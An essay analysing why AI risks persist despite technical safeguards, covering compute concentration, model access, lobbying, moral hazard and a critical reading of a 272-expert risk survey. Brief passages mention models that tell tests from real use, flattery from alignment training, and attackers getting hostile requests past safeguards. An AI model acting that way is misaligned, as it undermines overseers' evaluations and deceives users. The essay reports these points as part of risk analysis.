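# Why AI risks persist despite safeguards: compute scale, model access and the tie between commercial and political power

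## Structural causes of AI risk and the terms needed to discuss them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm when they fail or when someone misuses them. They can also do harm by changing the conditions under which companies, workers and governments deal with one another. Most safety work involves technical safeguards, which are measures that act on a model or system. Developers train a model to behave well, filter its inputs and outputs, and protect it from theft. A structural driver is a cause of risk that lies in markets, incentives or institutions, outside the design of any single system.

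Structural drivers matter because some AI risks could remain even if every developer's technical safeguards worked perfectly, which they do not. With perfect safeguards, models would follow their instructions and give no help to criminals, and nobody could steal them. Employers could still replace much of their staff with these models, and most of the income could still go to the few companies that own the models and the machines they run on. Two governments, each afraid that the other would get ahead, could still hand military decisions to AI sooner than either wanted. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts expected several AI risks to stay high even after practical efforts to reduce them, and traces much of this to structural causes.

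### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, as when a fraudster fakes a video to trick people out of their money. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division covers only the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which involves examining how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how those incentives affect what people do with the technology.

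One example of a structural cause is the railways of Europe before the First World War. Armies had planned their mobilisation around interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but on one prominent reading, this helped turn a crisis in which most states acted defensively into a very large war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

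A risk can grow in this way because each decision makes sense given what everyone else is doing. Suppose one insurer automates its claims office and cuts its prices. Its competitors must do the same or lose customers, and the clerks they dismiss find that every other insurer is dismissing clerks too. The software works, and no manager wants to harm the clerks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention this kind of labour displacement, along with monopoly where AI favours big companies and the erosion of privacy where AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

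Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer something close to a test, which is whether changing one person's behaviour would much reduce the risk. With accidents and misuse it may, if that person is the careless engineer or the malicious user. In the insurance example, a single scrupulous manager changes very little because other firms face the same prices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

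Structural causes can also lie behind an event that looks like a plain accident. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Incentives thus led developers to disable a safeguard that would probably have worked, so an explanation of why AI risks persist despite safeguards must also consider whether developers use the safeguards they have.

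Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out a drawback of the word "structural" in a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. It sounds as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. His worry applies to the Uber case, where particular engineers switched off a brake. A structural cause is one that would push the next team the same way, and identifying it leaves open whom to blame. One event can have incompetent, malicious and structural causes at once, so the three terms are more useful for classifying causes than events.

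*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those from the widespread use of capable AI across society and the economy. These overlap largely with structural risks, but "systemic" describes how widely a harm spreads, while "structural" describes where it comes from.

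### Where technical safeguards act

Harm from an AI model arises through a series of steps. The model acquires an ability during training, its developer decides to release the model, someone gains access and makes a request, the model produces an output, and the output affects the world. Each kind of safeguard breaks this chain at a different point.

Two of the safeguards act during training. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as material on virology, from a model's training text so that the ability never forms. Alignment training shapes what the model tends to do with the abilities it has. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The ratings are an imperfect guide, and one known result is a model that flatters its users.

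Before a developer releases a model, evaluators run standard sets of tasks to measure whether it could help with, say, a cyberattack, and red teams (people who act as attackers) search for ways to make it misbehave. A bad result should lead the developer to delay the release or add protections. According to Bengio and colleagues, such testing became less reliable during 2025, as models more often distinguished a test from real use.

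Weight security aims to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's filters and can retrain it to drop its refusals. When someone uses the model, separate filtering programs screen the user's request and the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. After release, developers watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, and they can mark AI-generated images and text so that others can trace them.

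All of these safeguards can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* update on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers given ten tries could still get a hostile instruction past a leading model about half the time, although the rate had been falling. Developers therefore layer their safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, which they call defence in depth.

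Layering safeguards does much less to reduce structural risk. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may play a smaller part against systemic risks. A filter needs a bad output to block, and in the chain above there is none when the insurer's software settles a claim correctly, however many clerks have lost their jobs. The same report tabulates the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which set out the dangers each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and a few other risks, but none lists mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Good security may even add to the concentration of power, because keeping a powerful model away from criminals also keeps it in the hands of the company that owns it.

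### The supply chain

The AI supply chain, from silicon to the user, includes many companies, and some are much easier to replace than others. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, divide the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data, models and applications. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) takes this scheme from Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025).

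Compute is the specialised computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. People in the field often measure it in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. The supply of these chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and no other company has managed to sell a machine of the same type. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses those machines to make chips for other firms. Its managers said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips built for this work, used TSMC technology. Nvidia designs most of these accelerators but has no factory of its own. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates that put Nvidia's share of the main type of AI chip above 80%. Nvidia's software layer, CUDA, has in effect become the industry standard, which makes it harder to switch to another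 designer's chips.

The chips are housed in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The largest owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the very large cloud and data-centre companies known as hyperscalers. A cloud company rents out its machines over the internet, so a customer can train or run a model without building a data centre.

Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. They are the main customers for compute at the largest scale, and they also need data and engineers, who are scarce and expensive. Google supplies much of this itself because it designs chips and runs a cloud as well as training models. OpenAI and Anthropic started without their own chips or data centres and, as Frost and colleagues describe, are building capacity through partnerships and investment deals.

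The firms further down build on a frontier developer's model. A company with a legal-research tool, for example, may send each customer's question to the model over the internet, pay by the amount of text and present the answer under its own name. It depends on the developer for the model's price and quality, and for permission to use it. Economists and regulators call the ability to use a model at all "model access". It ranges from unrestricted use inside the developer to paid, restricted or refused use outside. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to its GPT-4 model, which put them ahead of their competitors.

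Users come last, and they include hospitals, schools and ministries as well as individuals. They often have no say in which model they use. If many applications depend on one model, a fault in it affects them all at once.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, let firms bypass part of this chain. A firm that uses one no longer needs the developer's permission, though it still needs chips.

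Chip and cloud companies also depend on the developers for revenue, and have invested in their own customers: Microsoft and Nvidia in OpenAI, Google and Amazon in Anthropic. Still, an application builder can usually change its model supplier more easily than a frontier developer can do without Nvidia, or Nvidia without TSMC. Korinek and Vipra surveyed the market in late 2024 and found fierce competition among models and very little among chips.

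### Costs, scale and feedback

A few ideas from economics explain why this chain might concentrate power, and they apply to ordinary businesses as well as to data centres.

A fixed cost stays the same however much a business produces, and a marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. A baker buys the oven once but pays for flour with every loaf. For an AI model, training is the big fixed cost, now hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system built from scratch. The marginal cost of answering one more question is a tiny fraction of a cent or, for a long task, perhaps a few dollars.

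Economies of scale occur when the average cost per unit falls as output grows, usually because a large fixed cost is spread over more units. If *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the marginal cost and *q* the number of units, the average cost is *F*/*q* + *c*. For a bakery that spends $5,000 on an oven and $1 on flour for each loaf, the average cost is $6 a loaf at 1,000 loaves and $1.10 at 50,000. Once *F*/*q* is small relative to *c*, further growth lowers the average cost very little. An AI company's advantage from scale therefore depends heavily on how much of its spending goes on training, which is a fixed cost, and how much on serving customers, which is a marginal cost.

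A barrier to entry is an obstacle that a new firm must overcome before it can compete and that established firms have already overcome. In a city that limits taxi licences, for example, a new driver has to buy one before taking the first fare. In AI, the price of compute is the obvious candidate. Talent is another, because most people who know how to train frontier models already work for the leading companies, and a new company must pay them extra to move.

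An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Someone who burns damp wood enjoys the warmth, but the whole street breathes the smoke. Similarly, a fake intimate image harms its victim, but that harm never appears in the accounts of the company whose model made it. An externality can also be a benefit. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that delays a release for more safety work bears the cost of the delay alone, while society at large benefits from the added safety.

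Self-reinforcing feedback occurs when the result of a process strengthens its cause, so that a lead tends to grow. A football club wins, earns prize money, buys better players and wins again. But the loop can weaken if each new star adds less than the last, which lets poorer clubs catch up. The same may hold for AI companies that learn from their users' data. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans in which lagging firms gain ground when the returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

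Saeri and colleagues name three structural drivers of AI risk in a single line and hold that safeguards on the model cannot resolve them. Economies of scale in compute would favour the companies that can finance the most compute, because they spread the cost of chips, data centres and training over more customers. Self-reinforcing advantages from model access would arise if the company with the strongest model could use it to build the next one faster than its rivals. Feedback between commercial and political power would mean that money from AI buys influence over laws and public contracts, which then brings in more money.

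## What 272 experts judged, and how far their numbers support the explanation

Saeri and colleagues wanted to rank AI risks by severity and to learn who is exposed to each one and who should deal with it. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. This gives people a chance to correct misunderstandings and weigh arguments they had missed, with less pressure to agree with the most senior person. The team had not set out to explain why the risks persist, and added the structural explanation afterwards, when they interpreted what the experts had written.

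### How the survey worked

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025. Each had worked for at least two years in a relevant job or produced at least three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. The list of 24 risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts about 1,700 risks from earlier frameworks.

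Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so the ratings came from 24 overlapping panels of very different sizes. The largest panel, with 163 people, rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. Eighty people rated power centralization, the concentration of power and resources in a few hands. Sixty-eight rated competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that make unsafe releases more likely, and only 34 rated environmental harm.

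For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Fifteen points on "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance of harm that bad. To count as catastrophic, an outcome had to kill more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or do comparable damage that can't be priced, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent. An expert thinking about lost wages could choose the top level much more readily than one thinking about deaths. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion also fit no level, because after a trial run the team raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" without raising the upper limit of "severe".

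The experts did this exercise twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI risks. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address them. The experts got little more detail than that, because Saeri and colleagues feared that a precise figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor their answers. Saeri and colleagues accept that the experts may have had different policies in mind.

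### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the average fell for every risk, though never below 5%. It stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralization (11%).

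Two of these names overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers the abilities themselves, such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or a system pursuing goals that nobody intended. The table also includes two risks that dropped below 10%, one of which is misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against human goals or values.

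| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall as a share of the starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 58% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 39% |
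| Environmental harm | about 17% | 12% | 29% |

The figures with mitigations are whole numbers, so each percentage in the last column could be off by a few points. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which recalculates the average many times from random redraws of the same raters. They indicate how much the average depends on who happened to be on the panel, but not whether the panel was right.

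In a separate question, all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, whatever their specialty. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5% of experts, just behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts. Concern about concentrated power therefore extends well beyond the 80 people who rated its severity.

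### Where the explanation comes from

The three drivers come from one sentence in the paper's discussion, where Saeri and colleagues write that the experts' rationales attributed much of the persistence of the five risks to structural dynamics. They describe the driver concerning models as "self-reinforcing advantages from model access". Some retellings add the word "market", which introduces a different advantage, access to customers. The team itself inferred that technical safeguards cannot resolve these dynamics, and from that inferred its advice about competition policy and labour protection.

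The rationales were comments that experts could add to their ratings. The research team summarised them with some help from language models and checked the result. The main text doesn't report how many experts offered each reason, so "much of" could mean most of the panel or a dozen people. Even a count would need careful interpretation, because the experts saw one another's comments and AI-written summaries between rounds, and a reason that was common in November might have started with one person in September.

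The team's website is more cautious than the paper. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the persistence of these risks "may" sometimes stem from structural dynamics, such as competition between companies or countries, the replacement of human labour, and trends toward market concentration. Only market concentration comes close to anything in the paper's list, and the website's list omits compute, model access and political influence. The team gave two rather different lists for the same data, which suggests that both illustrate a general idea rather than report findings about particular causes.

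Saeri and colleagues also published three to five of the comments on each risk, chosen partly because they were typical. These comments give some idea of the basis for the sentence.

The clearest support for the compute argument is a comment on power centralization. Its writer expected established companies to put pressure on new laboratories through control of compute and distribution, exclusive supply deals, bundling, influence over standards and patent suits. This pressure might close valuable startups or force their sale. The writer added, "Pragmatic mitigations target safety, not competition", and noted that antitrust action is slow. The comment is almost a short version of the structural explanation. But the writer was explaining a rating of "severe", which covers losses between $100 million and $10 billion, whereas the 11% figure is for catastrophic harm, the next level up.

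Another expert said their own AI startup had struggled to get dedicated chips from the main cloud providers, which favoured their existing large customers, many of which were also shareholders. This is evidence of a barrier to entry, but it comes from one company at an unspecified time. A different expert said that ten companies, most of them now in AI, made up 38% of the S&P 500 share index, and acknowledged that this might be a bubble. That figure shows that the index is concentrated but doesn't show why.

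One expert wrote that racing directly leads very large developers to lobby more for deregulation. Another thought that companies should bear far more of the responsibility to the extent that they undermine regulation. Both comments concern only the first half of the supposed loop, from profit to politics. The second half, from politics back to profit, appears only in a hypothetical case where three dominant AI companies sell data to a government for surveillance.

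The model-access argument has the least support. None of the published comments describes a company that uses its best model to build the next one faster than its rivals. The closest comment came from an expert who feared that rich countries with AI resources would pull further ahead of poor ones. The definition of power centralization that the experts read mentioned those "with access to or ownership of powerful AI systems", so a comment about access may partly repeat the survey's wording.

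Some comments point the other way. One expert believed there were "very easy things" industry could do to cool the race and avoid acute catastrophes. Developers could set up a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police one another and set minimum safety standards. Governments could help with small nudges, such as making it easier to share incident reports. The expert was less sure about races between countries.

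### Testing the explanation against the numbers

If some risks stay high because of structural causes that technical safeguards cannot address, better safeguards should lower those risks least. The survey cannot test this cleanly because its mitigation scenario includes governments, so experts could imagine new competition law or limits on compute as well as better filters. The 11% left for power centralization is what remained after all the efforts, by anyone, that each expert considered practical. To isolate technical safeguards, the team would have needed one scenario in which developers improve their models under unchanged policy, and another in which only policy changes.

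The published comments show that experts imagined different mitigations. The expert who wrote about squeezed startups thought of them as safety measures that leave competition alone. Another, commenting on dangerous capabilities, counted controls on compute and compulsory tests before release as mitigations. A third objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody in the nuclear industry tries to save money on safety. Estimates for two risks may therefore have fallen by different amounts simply because the raters had different policies in mind.

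Many experts may also have lowered all their ratings by a similar amount. On the five-point severity scale, the average fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks, a narrow range for risks as different as toxic content and bioweapons. One expert who lowered a probability by about five points wondered in the comments how much of the change was just a preference for round numbers.

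Taken at face value, the result for competitive dynamics (racing) fits the explanation worst. This is the most clearly structural of the six risks in the table, since it arises from incentives and no filter acts on it. Yet it fell by 58%, the largest proportional fall. In percentage points it fell about as far as dangerous capabilities, which started higher, so the result fits the explanation poorly on either measure. Governance failure, another structural risk, started at about 14% and also ended below 10%.

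The experts may have marked racing down because the mitigation scenario had assumed most of the problem away. A developer in a race cuts corners because it expects its rivals to do so, and it has much less reason to expect this when organisations and governments are all making an effort. The same goes for governance failure, which can hardly survive intact if governments act sensibly. On this reading, the 58% fall is no evidence that races are easy to stop in practice. But if the scenario assumes away the difficulty of getting everyone to act, the figures cannot show that this difficulty keeps the other risks high.

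Experts may also have counted harm from racing under other risks. Peter Slattery, one of the study's core team, called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", as Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a rushed release leads to a disastrous cyberattack, an expert might well count the damage under weapons and cyberattacks. The figure for racing could then be small even though racing contributes to several other risks.

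Power centralization fits the explanation better because it fell by 39%, somewhat less than weapons and cyberattacks (43%) or dangerous capabilities (44%). But rounding alone could account for most of that gap. A published 11% could be from 10.5% to 11.5%, so power centralization fell by between 36% and 42%. Weapons and cyberattacks fell by between 40% and 45%.

Environmental harm fell least, by roughly 29%, but it had the fewest raters and is only loosely connected to the three drivers. To explain why it persists, Saeri and colleagues quote a comment about the continuing energy use of data centres and large models. That harm is an externality, and it would exist in a fiercely competitive market too, because twenty small AI companies could use as much electricity as three large ones, or more.

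Dangerous capabilities is one of the five persistent risks, and weapons and cyberattacks is another. Both are largely about what AI systems can do and how people misuse them. The quoted expert on dangerous capabilities argued that new abilities emerge unpredictably as systems grow, and the reason given for cyberattacks was that there will always be attackers. These are reasons to expect imperfect technical safeguards whatever the market looks like. Saeri and colleagues report that experts also named race pressures and first-mover advantages as factors behind the most severe risks, so structural causes may well contribute, though the survey can't be used to tell how much.

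Which five risks make the group also depends on the threshold. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. Misalignment, at 9%, falls just below it. A threshold of 11.5% would exclude the two risks that best match the structural explanation: power centralization, and inequality and unemployment. A gap of one or two points means little when the interval for power centralization under business as usual is nearly 13 points wide.

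An average can also hide disagreement. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose one expert in ten gives a risk an 80% chance of catastrophe and the rest give it 3%. The average is then about 11%, although no expert gave that estimate.

Experts also interpreted the financial threshold in ways that raise some of the numbers. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. A study of inequality should record those engineers' losses, but some of the 11% for inequality and unemployment may refer to futures that few people would call a catastrophe. Other experts seem to have added up losses over the whole period. They treated about $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, and so judged that scams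 and cyberattacks had already passed it.

### The low rating for compute providers

The experts also judged how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They rated AI infrastructure providers (companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data) the least vulnerable group, with a median of 2 out of 5 for most risks, and gave them comparatively little responsibility. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

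Low vulnerability is expected if compute concentrates power, because the companies that own it gain from the concentration and have little to fear. The low responsibility is more surprising, because the survey's definition of responsibility included how far a group causes or contributes to the harm. Experts who saw compute as a root cause of several of the worst risks would presumably have assigned its owners more responsibility.

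The survey's design may explain some of the low rating for infrastructure providers. The category combines data suppliers with cloud companies, and experts may have counted Google, which is both a developer and an infrastructure provider, only as a developer. Most of the 24 risks, such as toxic content or loss of privacy, also have little to do with who owns the chips, which lowers the category's overall rating. Elsewhere, Saeri and colleagues include infrastructure providers among the groups with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. Some experts strongly disagreed with the low rating, including the one whose startup could not get chips. The ratings do not refute the compute argument, but they make it unlikely that most of the panel had it in mind.

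### How far to trust the panel

The panel was partly self-selected. The team invited 826 people, found through its own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) took part. Others came through professional networks or volunteered. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to accept such an invitation. Each participant then rated the risks closest to their own work. Among those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine participants worked at a frontier AI company.

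How well the experts' judgments support the structural explanation depends as much on their kind of expertise as on their level of concern. The entry requirements covered AI risk and governance but not industrial economics. A specialist in AI safety can be an excellent judge of whether a model will help with a cyberattack without having any special insight into whether the cost of chips keeps competitors out.

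Earlier studies give some reason to suspect that experts on catastrophic risks overestimate them. In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and experts on several global dangers. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

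Superforecasters are not clearly better guides than the experts, however. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that on the 38 shorter-term questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had underestimated it more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason not to dismiss the experts as alarmists. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may not be good at judging the chance of a million deaths, let alone the effects of market structure.

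More discussion may not settle the matter either. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, debated and tried to find events by 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the worried group gave such arguments more weight.

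The structural explanation is an argument of this kind, linking the cost of compute to market concentration, then to political influence, and finally to very large-scale harm. A panel of people who find such chains persuasive would tend to endorse it, but a panel of superforecasters might well not.

Saeri and colleagues anticipate much of this. They chose domain experts because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack, and they accept that the experts' probabilities may be less well calibrated. They describe the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, and Slattery told Burnham that the study identifies risks worth attention now without claiming that they will happen. They attribute the lower figures in forecasting tournaments partly to stricter definitions, since one tournament required 800 million deaths and their study required one million. They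 also note that their results match a forecasting platform's to within an order of magnitude. That standard is loose, because a true probability of 2% would count as agreeing with an estimate of 11%, though 2% is far below the threshold for a "persistent" risk.

When Slattery (2026) announced the study in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the experts' probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, people may be linking AI with dangers that exist anyway. This matters most for environmental harm and inequality, which were serious problems long before AI. If experts counted some of the existing danger, their estimates for these risks would fall little under mitigations aimed at AI, and the risks would look persistent for reasons unrelated to AI companies.

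Economists would be better placed to judge the market part of the explanation, but the surveys of their views on AI cover other questions. In autumn 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago polled finance experts on whether investment in AI endangers the wider economy, and whether lending by chip suppliers to their own customers adds to the danger. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) quotes panellists who disagreed about this lending. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought it makes the system more fragile, while Jonathan Parker of MIT thought it keeps losses inside the industry and away from banks. Their disagreement about financial risk has little bearing on whether large AI companies can shut out competitors or whether safeguards work.

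The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant, at least to inequality and unemployment. The survey covered 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. The structural explanation depends on those economic effects, which a panel chosen for its knowledge of AI risk is not well equipped to predict.

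## The view that market structure and incentives keep the risk high

Economists, competition lawyers and AI researchers had argued for parts of the structural explanation before the survey began, and their arguments do not depend on the 272 experts' views. These earlier writers assume that AI companies and governments mostly respond sensibly to their incentives, and argue that those incentives leave a great deal of risk in place.

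### How a lead could reinforce itself

A developer that buys more compute than its rivals can train a better model, which its own researchers can use to work faster. Revenue from the model can pay for more compute. It can also pay for lobbying, which may bring public contracts and favourable rules that protect the company while it trains the next model. One of the panel's experts called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

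Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe cloud computing and chips as oligopolies, markets that a few firms control, with three companies dominating the cloud. A company that works at several levels of the supply chain has extra ways to defend itself. For example, a cloud company with a stake in a developer could charge that developer less than it charges the developer's rivals, or serve it first when chips are short.

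American competition law might not prevent this. In a 2009 case, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply to the public. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because AT&T had no duty to sell to them at all.

Narechania and Sitaraman point out that corporate lobbying can keep an issue off the political agenda or block a regulation, and that powerful companies also lobby on tax and labour law. If much of the public gets its information through a few models, the owners of those models can influence political debate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that large AI companies benefit when governments treat them as national assets. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* warns that these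 companies could capture public infrastructure.

Narechania and Sitaraman therefore reject the advice to wait until the technology matures. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little about a new technology to control it well, but by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to resist them.

Revenue plainly buys compute. The other links are claims that still need testing, and each depends on a condition that might not hold.

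| Claimed link | What must be true |
|---|---|
| More compute gives a developer a better model than its rivals have | Rivals cannot catch up through cheaper or cleverer training |
| A better model brings more revenue | Many customers will pay extra for it, even when cheaper models are available |
| A better model speeds up research | The developer's private models help it more than the models on sale help its rivals |
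| Revenue buys political influence | The spending changes what governments do, and opponents do not cancel its effect |
| Influence protects the company's position | The resulting rules and contracts help the company more than they help its competitors |

The first condition already looks doubtful in at least one case. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat leading American models with a fraction of the resources, and Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* restated the antimonopoly view after that.

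Even if more compute brings in more revenue, and that revenue buys more compute, a lead need not grow. Suppose one developer has 20% more compute than its rival, and both spend the same share of their revenue on compute. If the extra compute makes the leader's revenue 30% higher than the rival's, its lead in compute grows to 30% in the next round of spending. If revenue is only 10% higher, the lead shrinks to 10%. Political influence could still preserve a lead that the market would erode, for example through a licensing rule that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

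### Why a developer might release too early

A company could dominate the market and still be careful. Saeri and colleagues explain that developers might not be careful because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when other people bear much of the harm.

Suppose delaying a model for more safety work would cost its developer $2 billion and avoid $10 billion of expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability). The developer would bear only 5% of that harm, or $0.5 billion, and users and the public would bear the rest. Because $0.5 billion is less than the cost of the delay, the developer releases the model, even though the delay would have left society $8 billion better off.

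That last figure is the developer's loss, used as a simplified measure of society's loss. If some customers switch to another company, society loses less than $2 billion. But people who have to wait for a useful model also lose something that the developer's accounts don't include.

A developer delays when *sH* is greater than *C*, where *C* is its cost of delay, *H* is the expected harm avoided and *s* is the share of that harm it bears. Here *s* has to exceed 20%. Liability law could achieve this without making the developer pay for all of the harm. If courts made it pay for a quarter, its expected bill would be $2.5 billion, and delay would be cheaper.

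Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets could lose at most that amount, so even under full liability its expected loss would be $1 billion, and it would still release the model if it expected to earn more than that. Saeri and colleagues mention compulsory insurance, which would make the company pay for some of the risk in advance, but an insurer would also struggle to pay a $1 trillion claim.

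Reputation can have the same effect as liability. If the developer also expected to lose $1.8 billion in future business from the harm, its total expected loss would rise to $2.3 billion and it would delay. This works only if customers can trace the harm to the company and care enough to leave. They may stay if the victims are strangers, or if every other supplier looks just as risky.

The cost of delay also depends on what competitors do. Suppose $1.6 billion of the $2 billion is business lost to rivals who release in the meantime. If all developers delayed together, this developer's cost would fall to $0.4 billion, less than the $0.5 billion of harm it would bear, and delay would pay even without new liability. Saeri and colleagues call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would do better by acting together but each loses by acting alone.

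The example also assumes that the developer knows how much harm to expect. A developer that sincerely but mistakenly expected $1 billion in harm would release the model even if it had to pay for all of the harm. Better incentives give the developer a reason to look for errors in its estimate, but they do not correct those errors.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the public depends on other people's precautions in many industries. Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft, but compulsory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the people who can. Comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. Saeri and colleagues worry that precautions by developers and governments, the two groups the panel held most responsible, could weaken together, because competitive pressure gives a developer less reason to be cautious and more reason to lobby for weaker rules.

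### Acemoglu and Johnson on who steers technology

Besides the unintended harm that moral hazard concerns, companies can cause harm by getting what they want from AI, such as a smaller wage bill. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the direction of technology is a political choice. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) summarises their position as the view that institutions and control of the technology determine whether its gains reach most people or only an elite.

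Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that better machines do not raise living standards automatically, and Britain's Industrial Revolution is one of their main examples. For decades, factory output grew much faster than wages. Workers gained a larger share later, as new industries created more jobs and workers won the power to organise and vote.

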